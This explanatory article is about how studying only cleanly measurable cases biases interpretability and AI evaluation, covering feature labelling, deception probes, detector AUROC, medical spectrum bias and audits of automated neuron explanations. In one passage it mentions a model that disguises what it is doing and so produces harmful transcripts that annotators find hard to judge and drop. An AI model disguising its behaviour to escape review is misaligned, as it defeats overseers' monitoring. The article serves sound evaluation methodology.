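# How Studying Only Cleanly Measurable Cases Biases Interpretability and AI Evaluation

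## What does it mean to study only clean cases, and why do researchers do it?

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained AI model, and AI evaluation measures what a model can do and how it behaves. Researchers in both fields often keep only the cases they can label, score or explain with confidence, and draw their conclusions from those. Studying only these clean cases is often sensible and sometimes unavoidable, but it biases a finding whenever the excluded cases would have changed the result.

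Feature labelling is a typical example of studying only clean cases. A feature is a unit that yields a number for every stretch of text a language model processes, zero for most texts and high for a few. To find out what a feature represents, researchers usually give a second language model the ten sentences with the highest numbers and have it write a short description of what they share. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tests this procedure. If all ten sentences come from recipes, the label will be something like "cooking instructions". But the feature may also have been active, at lower levels, on 390 other sentences in the same collection, which nobody has read. The detection test, a common check on labels, leaves out these sentences too. In this test, a language model uses the label to tell the feature's strongest sentences from random ones on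 which the feature is inactive, so the label can get a perfect score regardless of what the 390 are about.

Coverage is the share of relevant cases that remain in the analysis after exclusions. Here it is ten out of 400, or 2.5%. Low coverage can be acceptable when cases are chosen at random, as in an opinion poll, which covers a far smaller share of a country's population. But these ten sentences were chosen because they are extreme.

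### The objects of study

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, and an activation is the number that a neuron produces for a given input. Many neurons do not stand for a single concept, which makes networks harder to interpret. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that is active for images of both cats and cars. A leading hypothesis is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons and using the same neurons for different concepts.

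Researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to undo the overlap. It is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few active features out of many. The activations for a sentence about a bakery in Lyon might become three active features, which one could name "France", "bread" and "small shops", while thousands of others stay at zero. Training uses no labels, so the SAE produces only numbered features, and someone has to work out afterwards what each one responds to. The usual evidence is a feature's top-activating examples, the inputs that activate it most strongly. An interpretability score then measures how well a written explanation predicts when the feature is active. In one version, a language model predicts the activation at each word from the explanation alone, and the score is the correlation between the predictions and the true values.

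A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism behind one behaviour. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a language model usually continues with "Mary". A circuit for this behaviour would include the components that detect the repeated name and those that carry the other name to the output.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a property such as truth or deception. They run sentences like "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" through the model, record the activations, and fit a rule that separates the true sentences from the false. Papers often report two measures of how well such detectors work. The AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detection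 rate at a fixed false-alarm rate is the share of positive cases the detector catches when its threshold flags, say, 1% of the negative cases. A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most lies at a threshold that allows few false alarms.

Benchmarks are sets of tasks with a way of grading the answers, often an answer key. An item is flawed if its key is wrong (say, it lists 17 × 6 as 112 instead of 102), its environment is broken, or its grading rejects correct answers. Correcting the key can't fix an ambiguous item, because competent people can defend more than one label for it. For example, whether the comment "Nice work, genius" is an insult depends on who wrote it to whom.

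### Where cases drop out

Cases can drop out when researchers collect them, when they label or score them, and when they decide which results to publish.

The choice of texts alone can change what a neuron appears to do. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes neuron 221 in BERT, an early language model from Google. In one collection of sentences, the ones that activated the neuron most strongly suggested that it responded to song titles. In another, 58,645 Wikipedia sentences from a question-answering dataset, the top examples had nothing to do with song titles. Reading the first collection more carefully would not have revealed the problem. The paper attributes the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal space and partly to the small part of possible English that any common text collection contains.

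Researchers also filter features before scoring explanations of them. For SAEs trained on images, *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) removes features that are active on too much, are never or almost never active, or respond more to backgrounds. It then draws 1,000 at random from the remaining features that have five suitable pairs of test images. A language model uses an explanation of each feature to predict which image in each pair activates it more. Because the draw is random, the resulting accuracy fairly describes the pool of eligible features. It describes the whole SAE only if explanations would have worked about as well for the features that were filtered out. The share of features that can be scored can also vary greatly between models. To get roughly 250 active features for each experiment, van der Ben and colleagues sampled 300 candidates from a small model, Pythia-160M,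 but 2,000 from the larger Apertus-8B, where features were active less often. About five in six candidates were therefore usable for Pythia-160M, compared with one in eight for Apertus-8B.

Publication removes more cases, because a team that tries to trace the circuits behind ten behaviours and succeeds with two will probably write about only those two. Readers then cannot tell what fraction of the attempts succeeded. A similar selection happens when a paper displays its best features. On three of the four interpretability scores that van der Ben and colleagues tested, the ten or twenty top-scoring features under one random draw of example texts did not reliably overlap with the top scorers under another draw from the same collection. The ten best features in a display are therefore there partly by luck, and they would on average score lower on a second draw.

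Whether anyone can go back to a case depends on which of these points it was lost at. If a team publishes the list of features or benchmark items it removed, another team can score them. Records of failed attempts to find a circuit exist only in the files of the people who made them, and there is no record of a kind of sentence that never entered the collection.

### Why researchers leave cases out

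The simplest reason to study only clean cases is that wrong labels make measurements inaccurate. If a probe classifies 100 statements correctly but ten of the labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is 90%, and it could score higher only by reproducing the annotators' mistakes. Removing the ten mislabelled statements would raise the score to 100%, the probe's true accuracy.

Researchers also need cases with a known answer to test new methods. If a circuit-finding method returns a strange result on an unstudied behaviour, they cannot tell whether the method is faulty or the model really works that way. So they begin with behaviours that others have already explained, or with small networks built around a known algorithm, and check whether the method recovers the explanation or algorithm. A method that fails these tests is probably not trustworthy elsewhere, but passing them is weaker evidence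 that it is, because the method may still fail on harder cases.

Researchers also study only clean cases because it costs less. *SAGE* (2025) gives the example of an SAE with 16,000 features, each of which needs its own explanation, and *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) cites work that has extended automatic explanation to millions of features. Reading ten sentences for each of 16,000 features takes 160,000 readings. If each feature were active on 400 sentences, reading them all would take 6.4 million. Language models now do this reading more cheaply, but reading every sentence would still cost forty times as much, and most research groups would rather spend that money on more features or another model.

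These reasons justify different exclusions. The danger of wrong labels justifies removing flawed items, but not ambiguous ones, whose labels can be disputed without being wrong. Researchers need known answers when they first test a method, but that need weakens once they use the method to make claims about models in general. The effort of reading cases is a reason to read fewer of them, but not to choose the strongest, because a random sample of the same size takes as much effort to read.

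### The streetlight criticism

In an old joke, a man looks for his lost keys under a streetlight, though he dropped them elsewhere, because the light is better there. In 2023, Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, applied the image to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that tries to reverse-engineer a network's computations. He wrote in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that much of its progress had come from "streetlight interpretability", meaning projects with hand-picked models and tasks. The worry was that methods developed on such tasks would not keep pace with the AI systems people actually use. Bereska and Gavves adopted the term and connected it with publication bias, writing of "an unrealistic highlight reel of best-case performance".

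Leavitt and Morcos (2020) made an earlier version of this complaint, about intuition, in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. They argued that the field too often assumed, without testing, that a method reflects real properties of the model and that the individual examples on display represent the phenomenon they illustrate. One of their two case studies examined saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to drive a decision. The other examined single neurons, especially selective ones, which respond strongly to a single class of input such as cats. Selective neurons are easy to describe, and researchers had studied them at length. Yet when experimenters switched off single neurons in image classifiers, the highly selective ones were no more important to performance than the confusing ones. Leavitt and Morcos had also trained networks with a penalty on selectivity,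 and found that the networks could do largely without it and sometimes did better. In language models, however, another group found that switching off neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than switching off less selective ones. Still, the image results clearly show a clean subset giving the wrong impression of the whole. Leavitt and Morcos wanted researchers to keep using intuition and examples, but to show where an example lies in the full distribution. For the "cooking" feature, that would mean printing some of the 390 weaker sentences next to the top ten.

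Casper also tested the criticism by setting two puzzles that the solvers had not chosen. Each was a small network trained on labels from a hidden rule, which the solvers had to recover from the network. The first network sorted images of handwritten digits by their distance from one particular image, putting near and far images in one class and those in between in the other. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved it cleanly, showing that the network had developed detectors and "anti-detectors" for that image. The second network sorted pairs of numbers by a more complicated formula. The same two researchers explained how the network worked but did not find the formula. They argued that nobody could feasibly extract it, because the network seemed to be interpolating between nearby examples and had not learned a rule. Casper accepted the solution "with an asterisk" and suggested that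 hand-picked tasks may have encouraged the belief that networks generally learn neat programs, when many of them may only interpolate.

Two puzzles, both of which Casper called toys, cannot establish how often networks are intelligible when they weren't chosen for being easy to interpret. They do show that such networks can have clean explanations, and that the lack of one can be informative, since the second puzzle taught more about how networks learn than another tidy circuit would have. A commenter on Casper's post defended toy problems because they need few resources, are open to more people, and isolate one difficulty at a time, which suits methods that are not yet mature. The two disagree less than it seems, since Casper objected mainly to the proportion of work on toy problems and to conclusions that go further than the cases support.

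Every study leaves cases out, so an omission alone doesn't show that a result is biased. The result is biased if the excluded cases differ from the kept ones in the quantity the study reports. If a model would have solved the same share of the deleted benchmark items as of the remaining ones, deleting them only makes the score less precise. But if a probe detects flat lies and misses half-truths, its AUROC on flat lies overstates how well it will work in use, and half-truths may be what its users most need to catch. Comparing excluded cases with kept ones is difficult because researchers usually exclude cases that are hard to measure, but they seldom need to measure all of them. Having several people carefully examine a few dozen excluded cases, drawn at random, is often enough to reveal a large difference if there is one.

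## When does leaving cases out change the result?

Suppose a team wants to know what share of 1,000 transcripts of an AI model's conversations is harmful. Its annotators agree on 800 transcripts, of which 40 are harmful, so the team reports a rate of 5%. It leaves out the other 200 because the annotators could not agree on a label. If someone later examined those 200 with more context and found that 50 were harmful, the true rate would be 90 in 1,000, or 9%, nearly twice the reported rate.

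To put this in general terms, let c be the coverage, r the rate among the kept cases and q the rate among the dropped ones. The full rate is an average of r and q, weighted by the share of cases behind each:

full rate = cr + (1 − c)q

The study reports r. Subtracting the full rate from r gives the error:

error = r − cr − (1 − c)q = (1 − c)(r − q)

Here the error is 0.2 × (5% − 25%), or minus four percentage points, so the reported rate is too low. The formula holds for any average, such as a mean benchmark score. Survey researchers use it for the error caused by people who don't answer. The National Academies' *Studies of Welfare Populations* (2002) gives it as the nonresponse rate multiplied by the difference between respondents and nonrespondents.

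The error is the share of cases dropped times the gap between kept and dropped cases, so high coverage offers little protection when the gap is wide. A study with 95% coverage and an 80-point gap is off by four points, the same as a study with 50% coverage and an eight-point gap. Real surveys fit this pattern. A later National Academies report on nonresponse describes a compilation of 59 studies by Groves and Peytcheva, who found very little correlation between a survey's nonresponse rate and its bias.

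Even small exclusions matter when the outcome is rare. Suppose 2% of cases are unclear, and a model misbehaves in 5% of those and 0.1% of the clear ones. It then misbehaves in just under 0.2% of all cases (0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 5%). A study that leaves out the unclear cases would report 0.1%, about half the full rate.

### Worst-case bounds

Researchers usually know c and r but not q. NORC's *The Hidden 25 Percent*, an analysis of nonresponse in a large American survey from 1980, has the same problem. The survey's organisers knew how many people had not responded, but not how those people would have answered.

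The economist Charles Manski has developed a way to proceed without guessing the unknown rate q. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, lets q take every possible value and reports the resulting range. The full rate is 4% (40 in 1,000) if none of the 200 unclear transcripts is harmful, and 24% (240 in 1,000) if all of them are. The interval is 20 percentage points wide, the same as the share of transcripts left out. Collecting more transcripts would not narrow it if a fifth of them were still unclear.

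Many researchers find such intervals too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran helped to propose a similar worst-case analysis for surveys in 1954, but Manski recounts that by 1977 Cochran thought the resulting errors too large to be useful. Manski replies that a wide interval accurately describes what the data show, and that narrowing it requires an added assumption, which makes the conclusion less credible. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, a 2020 review of these methods, recommends adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each narrows the range. The review covers the effects of medical and social programmes, but its advice also applies to interpretability and AI evaluation.

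For the transcripts, it might be reasonable to assume that unclear cases are harmful at least as often as clear ones, which raises the lower end from 4% to 5%. Assuming also that at most half of the unclear cases are harmful lowers the upper end from 24% to 14%. A small audit narrows the range more than these assumptions do. If the team draws 40 of the 200 unclear transcripts at random and finds on close reading that ten are harmful, the rate among all 200 is probably between 14% and 40%, which puts the full rate between about 7% and 12%. Some transcripts will stay disputed however closely anyone reads them, which widens the interval.

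A team can also avoid the error by claiming less. For example, it can report that 5% of the transcripts its annotators could agree on were harmful, which is true whatever the other 200 contain. Manski is wary of this solution, and uses the streetlight joke to criticize fellow economists for a similar practice. When they can't estimate a policy's effect on the whole population, they estimate it for a subgroup where the data allow a precise answer, even if policymakers don't need to know about that subgroup. The narrower claim about transcripts misleads readers only if they take it for the rate in all conversations, which is probably what they wanted to know.

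### Missing at random and not at random

Whether the remaining cases can represent the missing ones depends on why those were left out. *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) worked out when an analyst can ignore the process that causes data to go missing. Statisticians now distinguish three situations, which van Buuren illustrates with a weighing scale in *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*. If the scale's batteries run out, the data are missing completely at random, because every object's weight was equally likely to go unrecorded. If the scale fails more often on soft surfaces, and the surface is recorded each time, the data are missing at random, because failures are random among objects weighed on the same surface. If the scale fails more often on heavy objects, the data are missing not at random, and the average of the recorded weights is too low.

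Data missing at random are fairly easy to correct. Suppose that 720 of the 1,000 transcripts are in English and 280 are in Portuguese, which the annotators read less well. They label 640 English transcripts, 16 of them harmful (2.5%), and 160 Portuguese ones, 24 of them harmful (15%). If the unclear transcripts in each language are harmful as often as the clear ones, they include another two harmful English transcripts and 18 harmful Portuguese ones. The corrected rate is 60 in 1,000, or 6%. The reported 5% was too low because English transcripts, which were less often harmful, were overrepresented in the labelled set.

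Dropping cases because they are hard to label usually leaves data missing not at random, because whatever makes a case hard to label tends to affect the result too. For example, a model that disguises what it is doing produces transcripts that are both harmful and hard to read. A question with two defensible answers divides annotators and also makes a model more likely to give an answer that the key rejects. Van Buuren gives a similar example from opinion polls, where people with weaker opinions may respond less often. Recording how difficult each case was would help only if some difficult cases stayed in. If a team drops every transcript above a certain difficulty, it has no labelled transcripts in that range to represent the ones it dropped.

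Manski thinks researchers assume far too readily that data are missing at random, and that the assumption is rarely credible when they only observe a population. The clear exception is an ideal randomised experiment, in which chance decides whose outcome under a treatment goes unseen. Some exclusions in AI research come close to this, such as when a server failure deletes an arbitrary tenth of the test runs. But if the server fails mainly on long runs, the lost runs are probably also the harder ones.

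### A change in ranking

Researchers often care less about a model's exact score than about which of two models is better. Excluding cases can change that ranking because it may not affect both models equally. In this invented example, a benchmark has 70 clean items and 30 ambiguous ones, and an answer to an ambiguous item counts as correct if it matches the label that most raters chose.

| | Clean items (70) | Ambiguous items (30) | All items (100) |
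|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 63 (90%) | 6 (20%) | 69 |
| Model B | 56 (80%) | 18 (60%) | 74 |

Model A leads by ten points on the clean items, but model B leads by five on the whole benchmark. The formula for rates also works for leads. A trails by 40 points on the ambiguous items, so dropping them overstates A's lead by 0.3 × (10 + 40), or 15 points. If both models had scored 50 points lower on the ambiguous items than on the clean ones, dropping the ambiguous items would have raised both scores by 15 points and left A's lead at ten. Whether B is the better model still depends on whether the majority label is a fair standard for ambiguous items.

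If nobody had scored the ambiguous items, A's total could be anything from 63 to 93 and B's anything from 56 to 86, so A's lead would lie between minus 23 and plus 37. Reporting only that range would hide that A did better on the items everyone could score. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) raises this objection to Manski's approach: two datasets can give the same bounds even though only one contains good evidence of an effect in some subgroup. It proposes reporting the subgroup's estimate as well as the bounds.

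### How dropping the middle flatters a detector

Leaving out borderline cases also makes a detector look better than it is. Suppose, for illustration, that cases range in severity from 1 to 10, with equally many at each level, and that levels 6 and above count as positive. The detector's score for a case is its severity plus random noise from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3. A case at level 5 then outscores one at level 6 about 41% of the time, but a case at level 1 outscores one at level 10 less than 2% of the time.

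The detector's AUROC is about 0.86 across all ten levels. If the researchers drop levels 4 to 7 because annotators disagree about them, it rises to about 0.94, although the detector hasn't changed. AUROC compares pairs of cases, and dropping a case removes every pair that includes it, so dropping 40% of the cases removes 64% of the pairs, including all the closest ones.

The effect is larger at a strict threshold. When the detector is allowed to flag only 1% of negative cases, it catches about 21% of the positives on the full range and about 47% on the reduced one. Someone who chose the threshold on the reduced range and then used the detector on the full range would catch about 36% of positives and flag 3% of negatives, three times the intended rate. Tests of probes that leave out borderline statements can have the same problem.

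### Spectrum bias in medicine

In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein warned in *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests* that a test can look more accurate than it is if a study includes too narrow a range of sick or healthy people. This problem became known as spectrum bias. Their two examples, the carcinoembryonic antigen and nitro-blue tetrazolium tests, had raised high hopes and then disappointed.

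Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain it in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* with simulations much like the severity example, in which a test measures an underlying trait with some error. People near the cut-off are the most likely to get a wrong result, so a test's accuracy depends on how many of them a study includes. They simulated two populations, each with the disease present in 20% of people. Where the trait followed a single bell curve, the test correctly identified 85% of people with the disease (its sensitivity) and 95% of people without it (its specificity). Where sick and healthy people formed two separate groups with few in between, sensitivity was 98% and specificity was 99%.

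Usher-Smith and colleagues also imagine a doctor choosing a test for bacterial infection. One study compares infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with people attending its orthopaedic clinic, and finds that the test has 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. Another study examines the general population and finds 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity. If one in ten of the doctor's patients has a bacterial infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection by the first study's figures and 50% by the second's.

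Several groups have tried to measure the inflation in real studies. They compare diagnostic odds ratios, which are the odds that a sick person tests positive divided by the odds that a healthy person does. Lijmer and colleagues reviewed 184 studies in 1999. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* reports that they found designs that recruit patients and healthy controls separately tended to overestimate this ratio threefold. That is a smaller change than it sounds, since it would make a test with 84% sensitivity and specificity look like one with 90% for both.

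The later estimates are less certain. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) analysed 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses and found that odds ratios were 4.9 times as high in studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls. Only five studies had this design, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 37.3, which includes 1, or no inflation. The effect was large for a test for one type of bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol abuse. The ratio was only 1.1 in the 37 studies that also recruited cases and controls separately but did not compare severe cases with healthy controls. This suggests that the contrast between the groups matters more than separate recruitment, though the 1.1 estimate is also imprecise.

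Other reviews mostly agree that the effect exists. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* (2013) reports consistent evidence for an effect of case-control designs, which recruit the sick and the healthy separately. In *The impact of including different study designs in meta-analyses*, Parker, Gómez Saez and colleagues (2012) looked at 95 meta-analyses and found that those that mixed designs had about three times the odds of reporting good accuracy as those that included only clinically relevant series of patients.

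The size of the effect varies from test to test. *Diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for the diagnosis of Chikungunya virus infection* compares case-control studies with studies that recruited at least some of their patients as a cohort. For tests that look for IgM antibodies, which appear early in an infection, sensitivity was 93.1% in the case-control studies and 83.2% in the others. Specificity was 99.3% and 96.1% respectively, so the false-alarm rate was more than five times as high in the others. For tests of the longer-lasting IgG antibodies, sensitivity hardly differed. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* found no material change after removing four studies with separate control groups. However, only five studies remained, and their pooled sensitivity of 80% had an interval from 59% to 92%, so the analysis could have missed a moderate change.

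The same bias appears in studies of police work. Specially trained American officers examine drivers for signs of drug use, and *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* re-examines the evidence for their accuracy. In a laboratory study, officers were worse at recognising low doses than high ones for every drug tested at both, but the study highlighted their accuracy at three and six times the usual prescription dose. A field study included only drivers whom other officers had already arrested for impaired driving and whose impairment was apparent on a brief examination.

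Rutjes (2005) notes in *Case-control and two-gate designs in diagnostic accuracy studies* that clear-cut comparisons can still be an advantage in the early investigation of a new test. For an overall evaluation, Rutjes wants the patients in such studies to resemble the mix doctors actually see.

### Inconclusive results

Sometimes the patient's condition is clear but the test result isn't. Suppose that, of 100 sick patients, 80 test positive, 10 test negative and 10 get an inconclusive result. Sensitivity is 89% if the researchers exclude the inconclusive results, 80% if they count them as misses and 90% if they count them as positive. Counting them as positive also makes every inconclusive result in a healthy person a false positive.

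*A systematic review of the clinical effectiveness of 64-slice or higher computed tomography angiography*, which covers scans of the heart's arteries, found that some studies counted unclear scans as positive, some counted them as false positives, and some left them out. The review describes exclusion as the least desirable option because it can favour the test, and its reviewer recalculated the results wherever a study gave the patients' true condition. Studies often omit the numbers needed to do this. In 2006, Rutjes and colleagues could not estimate the effect of leaving out uninterpretable results because fewer than half of the studies they examined reported on them.

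*Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* describes an argument by Shinkins and colleagues that different kinds of inconclusive result should be treated differently. A scan too blurred to read is invalid and resembles a missing value. A reading between clearly positive and clearly negative is valid, because it still provides information about the test. Flawed and ambiguous benchmark items differ in a similar way, since a broken environment yields no usable result but a disputed answer is still a real response to a real case. Even a blurred scan may not be missing at random, though. The patient may have moved, but the blur can also come from calcium deposits in the arteries, which are a sign of disease.

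Some studies now report results both with and without the inconclusive cases. *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound* tested ChatGPT on 300 masses, 155 of them malignant. Its main analysis counted inconclusive answers as errors, and a second analysis excluded them. Counting them as errors prevents a system from improving its score by declining hard cases. But it can be too strict, because a doctor who gets no answer can order another test, but may not know to do so after a wrong answer.

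### The direction of the error

In most of these medical examples, leaving cases out made the results look too good, but the formula also allows the opposite. If only four of the 200 unclear transcripts had been harmful, the full rate would have been 4.4%, and the reported 5% would have been too high. This could easily happen if annotators were mostly unsure about dark jokes and crime fiction.

Leaving cases out can also make accuracy look too low. Rutjes and colleagues compared studies of patients whom doctors had referred for a test with studies of everyone who had certain symptoms. The diagnostic odds ratio was half as high among the referred patients, with an interval of 0.3 to 0.9 for the ratio between the two groups. They suspect that doctors treat obvious cases without ordering the test and never refer people who are very unlikely to be ill, so both kinds of easy case are missing.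 An AI company would make the same mistake if it sent only uncertain transcripts to human reviewers and then tested its detector on the reviewed ones. In the severity example, testing only levels 4 to 7 would give an AUROC of about 0.68, compared with 0.86 for the full range.

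## What do a feature's strongest examples leave out?

Researchers who label features automatically often read only the strongest examples, and they often leave the weaker ones out of their tests too. Labels are more likely to be wrong about texts that activate the feature only weakly, so leaving these texts out can make a label look more accurate than it is, just as leaving out borderline cases does for a detector.

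### How automated explanation works

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a pipeline that later studies have reused. The pipeline runs ten million tokens of web text through a language model (a token is a word or part of a word) and records how strongly each feature responds to each token. It then selects 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which the feature is active. A second language model reads these excerpts, with the active tokens marked and their activations listed, and writes a short explanation of the feature. A language model then uses the explanation to predict where the feature is active in other excerpts, and the accuracy of these predictions gives the interpretability score.

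Researchers therefore choose examples twice, once for writing the explanation and once for scoring it. If they take the strongest examples both times, the score can't reflect what the explanation left out. Suppose that half of the 400 sentences that activate the "cooking instructions" feature come from recipes, including all the strongest, and the other half come from laboratory protocols, which also tell people to heat and stir things. The label is right every time if researchers test it on the strongest sentences and an equal number of inactive ones. If they instead draw the active sentences at random from all 400, the label misses half of them and its accuracy falls to 75%.

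The best-known early score for neuron explanations had this problem. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. They scored each explanation by simulation, in which GPT-4 used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations, and the predictions were then correlated with the true activations. According to Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, each score came from ten excerpts, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random.

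Paulo and colleagues call this choice "top-and-random" and describe it as the standard in the literature. For SAE features, the random half almost never includes a weak activation. If a feature is active in one excerpt in 10,000, only about one in 2,000 random sets of five will include an active excerpt.

Researchers accepted this bias because simulation is expensive and because scores based on only a few examples vary less when those examples are strong. Paulo and colleagues estimate that simulating 100,000 features on 100 excerpts each with the language model Llama 3.1 70B would cost $3,600 or $18,700, depending on the method. They propose simpler tests that make it affordable to use examples from the whole range. Detection, in which a language model picks out the excerpts that activate the feature, costs about $590 for the same number of features. In fuzzing, the language model reads excerpts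 with some tokens marked and judges whether the right tokens are marked. Embedding scoring uses a small model to turn the explanation and the excerpts into lists of numbers, ranks the excerpts by their similarity to the explanation, and uses AUROC to measure how well the ranking separates active excerpts from inactive ones.

Two studies can run the same test on different examples. For detection, Paulo and colleagues used active excerpts from the whole range of activation strengths, whereas van der Ben and colleagues used only the strongest. A detection score of 0.9 is therefore harder to achieve in the first study.

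Both studies choose their inactive excerpts at random, which also leaves out hard cases. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, gave an example in a 2024 blog post of a feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but few random excerpts contain "stop", so the label will probably pass. A proper test would need sentences like "The buses stop here", which fit the label but do not activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues suggest looking for such near misses among the examples of similar features. They also cite work in which many explanations did not distinguish a feature from the ones most similar to it.

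### An audit of the best explanations

The 2021 study of BERT had already shown that a neuron's strongest examples can mislead, since neuron 221 seemed to respond to song titles in one collection of sentences but not in another. Huang and colleagues tested how far the automatically written explanations of GPT-2 XL's neurons could be trusted. They audited only the top 0.6%, drawing 300 at random from the roughly 1,700 explanations that had scored 0.8 or higher.

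To test each explanation, they had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fitted it, put them into sentences, and checked whether the neuron was active. They also searched a large collection of text for passages that activated the neuron and checked whether these fitted the explanation. The neurons were active on 64% of the phrases that should have activated them, and the explanations fitted 50% of the passages that activated them. A neuron supposedly for days of the week responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and one for colours did not respond to "magenta".

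Huang and colleagues use an invented neuron to show how a bad explanation can get a high score. The neuron responds only to "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 mentions 2001, a random sample of five excerpts will include 2001, and so reveal the mistake, about 0.5% of the time. The rest of the time, the explanation can get a perfect score.

Among the 300 neurons, the original score correlated at −0.1 with a combined measure of accuracy in both directions. This is weaker evidence against the score than it seems, because all 300 explanations had scored between 0.8 and 1, and correlations tend to be low when one of the quantities hardly varies. The audit might have found a clear relationship if it had included poor explanations. Huang and colleagues also left out test sentences they judged wrong or ambiguous, but this probably made little difference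 because they found more than 95% valid.

A more serious objection is that the audit counts any activation above zero, however small. Bills and colleagues claimed only that, by GPT-4's assessment, an explanation scoring above 0.8 "accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behavior". The audit does not refute this claim, but it shows how little one can infer from it about the rest of a neuron's activity.

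### Explanations from the whole range

Paulo and colleagues tested how much the choice of examples matters by comparing explanations of the same features written from different examples. They used more than 500 features from an SAE trained on Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google. They scored each explanation on 100 excerpts that activated the feature, ten from each decile of activation strength, and 100 that did not. The table gives the median scores, where 0.5 is about chance.

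| Examples used to write the explanation | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random, from the whole range | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each part of the range | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Explanations written from the strongest examples were more specific. They were better at ruling out inactive excerpts but missed more of the active ones, especially the weakly active ones. Explanations written from examples across the whole activation range were also less accurate on weak activations than on strong ones, but the drop was smaller. Paulo and colleagues point out that scoring the explanations only on the strongest excerpts would have missed this difference.

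The median differences are small, at two points for detection and three or four for fuzzing. Showing the explaining model 40 excerpts rather than 10 had about the same effect. The explanations from the strongest examples even scored higher on the embedding measure. But a small median difference can hide large differences in both directions, as two of the features show.

The strongest examples of the first feature led to an explanation about buffers, things that separate or protect one thing from another. The feature also responded to "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and the explanation based on the whole range included these. The narrow explanation had a detection accuracy of 74%, compared with 93% for the wider one.

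The second feature had the opposite problem. Its strongest examples were clearly about food, often leftovers. Given examples from the whole range, the explaining model wrote about tokens near "prepositions, articles, and words that signal possession or quantity", which could describe almost any sentence. This explanation had a detection accuracy of 54%, while the one about food had 89%. Since the test included weak activations, most of those must have been related to food too, but the explaining model did not identify the pattern.

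So leaving out weak examples can be right when writing an explanation. It is much harder to justify when scoring one, because only a test on the whole range could show that the narrow explanation was worse for the first feature and better for the second. A team could write both kinds of explanation for every feature and keep the one that scores higher on the whole range. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of explaining a million features at $200, so a second set of explanations would not cost much.

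### What weaker activations respond to

In the buffer example, the weaker activations included other senses of a word. A feature can also respond weakly to the setting in which something usually appears. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe such a feature in DINOv3, an image-processing model. They used an image generator to produce pictures that activated the feature to different degrees. Pictures with low activations showed green surfaces with line markings, like a tennis court, often with no ball. Pictures with high activations always contained a tennis ball, but their surroundings varied more.

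Someone who knew only the strongest pictures would call this a tennis-ball feature, and if they used it to find tennis balls, they would get false alarms from empty courts. Zhou and colleagues give it as a single example, so it doesn't show how common such shifts are. The pictures also depend on the generator. When Zhou and colleagues repeated one of their other experiments with a generator trained only on faces, the explanations were noticeably worse.

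A feature can also become active for several different reasons. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Circuit Insights* by applying a method called CircuitLens to transcoders, which resemble SAEs but imitate the computation in part of a model. They took 100 examples per feature from the whole range of activation strengths, traced which earlier features and tokens had contributed to each activation, and grouped examples with similar causes. In layer 7 of the model they examined most closely, a feature's examples fell into 4.5 groups on average, compared with 1.05 in the first layer, where features mostly respond to single tokens. A short label written from a few top examples probably describes only the dominant group.

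Even reading examples from the whole activation range may not be enough to understand a feature. One feature in layer 12 was active on words with no clear pattern. When Golimblevskaia and colleagues kept only the tokens that had contributed to the activations, they found that the active words referred to particular things, often ones the text had already mentioned, and many were marked by words like "the", "this" or "former". Nobody could have seen this from the activations alone, because the feature was not active on the tokens that caused its activations.

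Golimblevskaia and colleagues' results do not settle whether examples from the whole range of activation strengths produce better explanations. The best explanations they tested came from the strongest examples in a dataset of 2.3 billion tokens. Explanations from the whole range used only 24 million tokens, about a hundredth as many, yet were competitive and sometimes beat standard explanations from larger datasets. Because the two approaches differed in both dataset size and sampling, it is unclear which made the difference. The researchers nonetheless conclude that sampling the whole range gives a more faithful picture of how a feature generally behaves.

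### Texts that should activate a feature but don't

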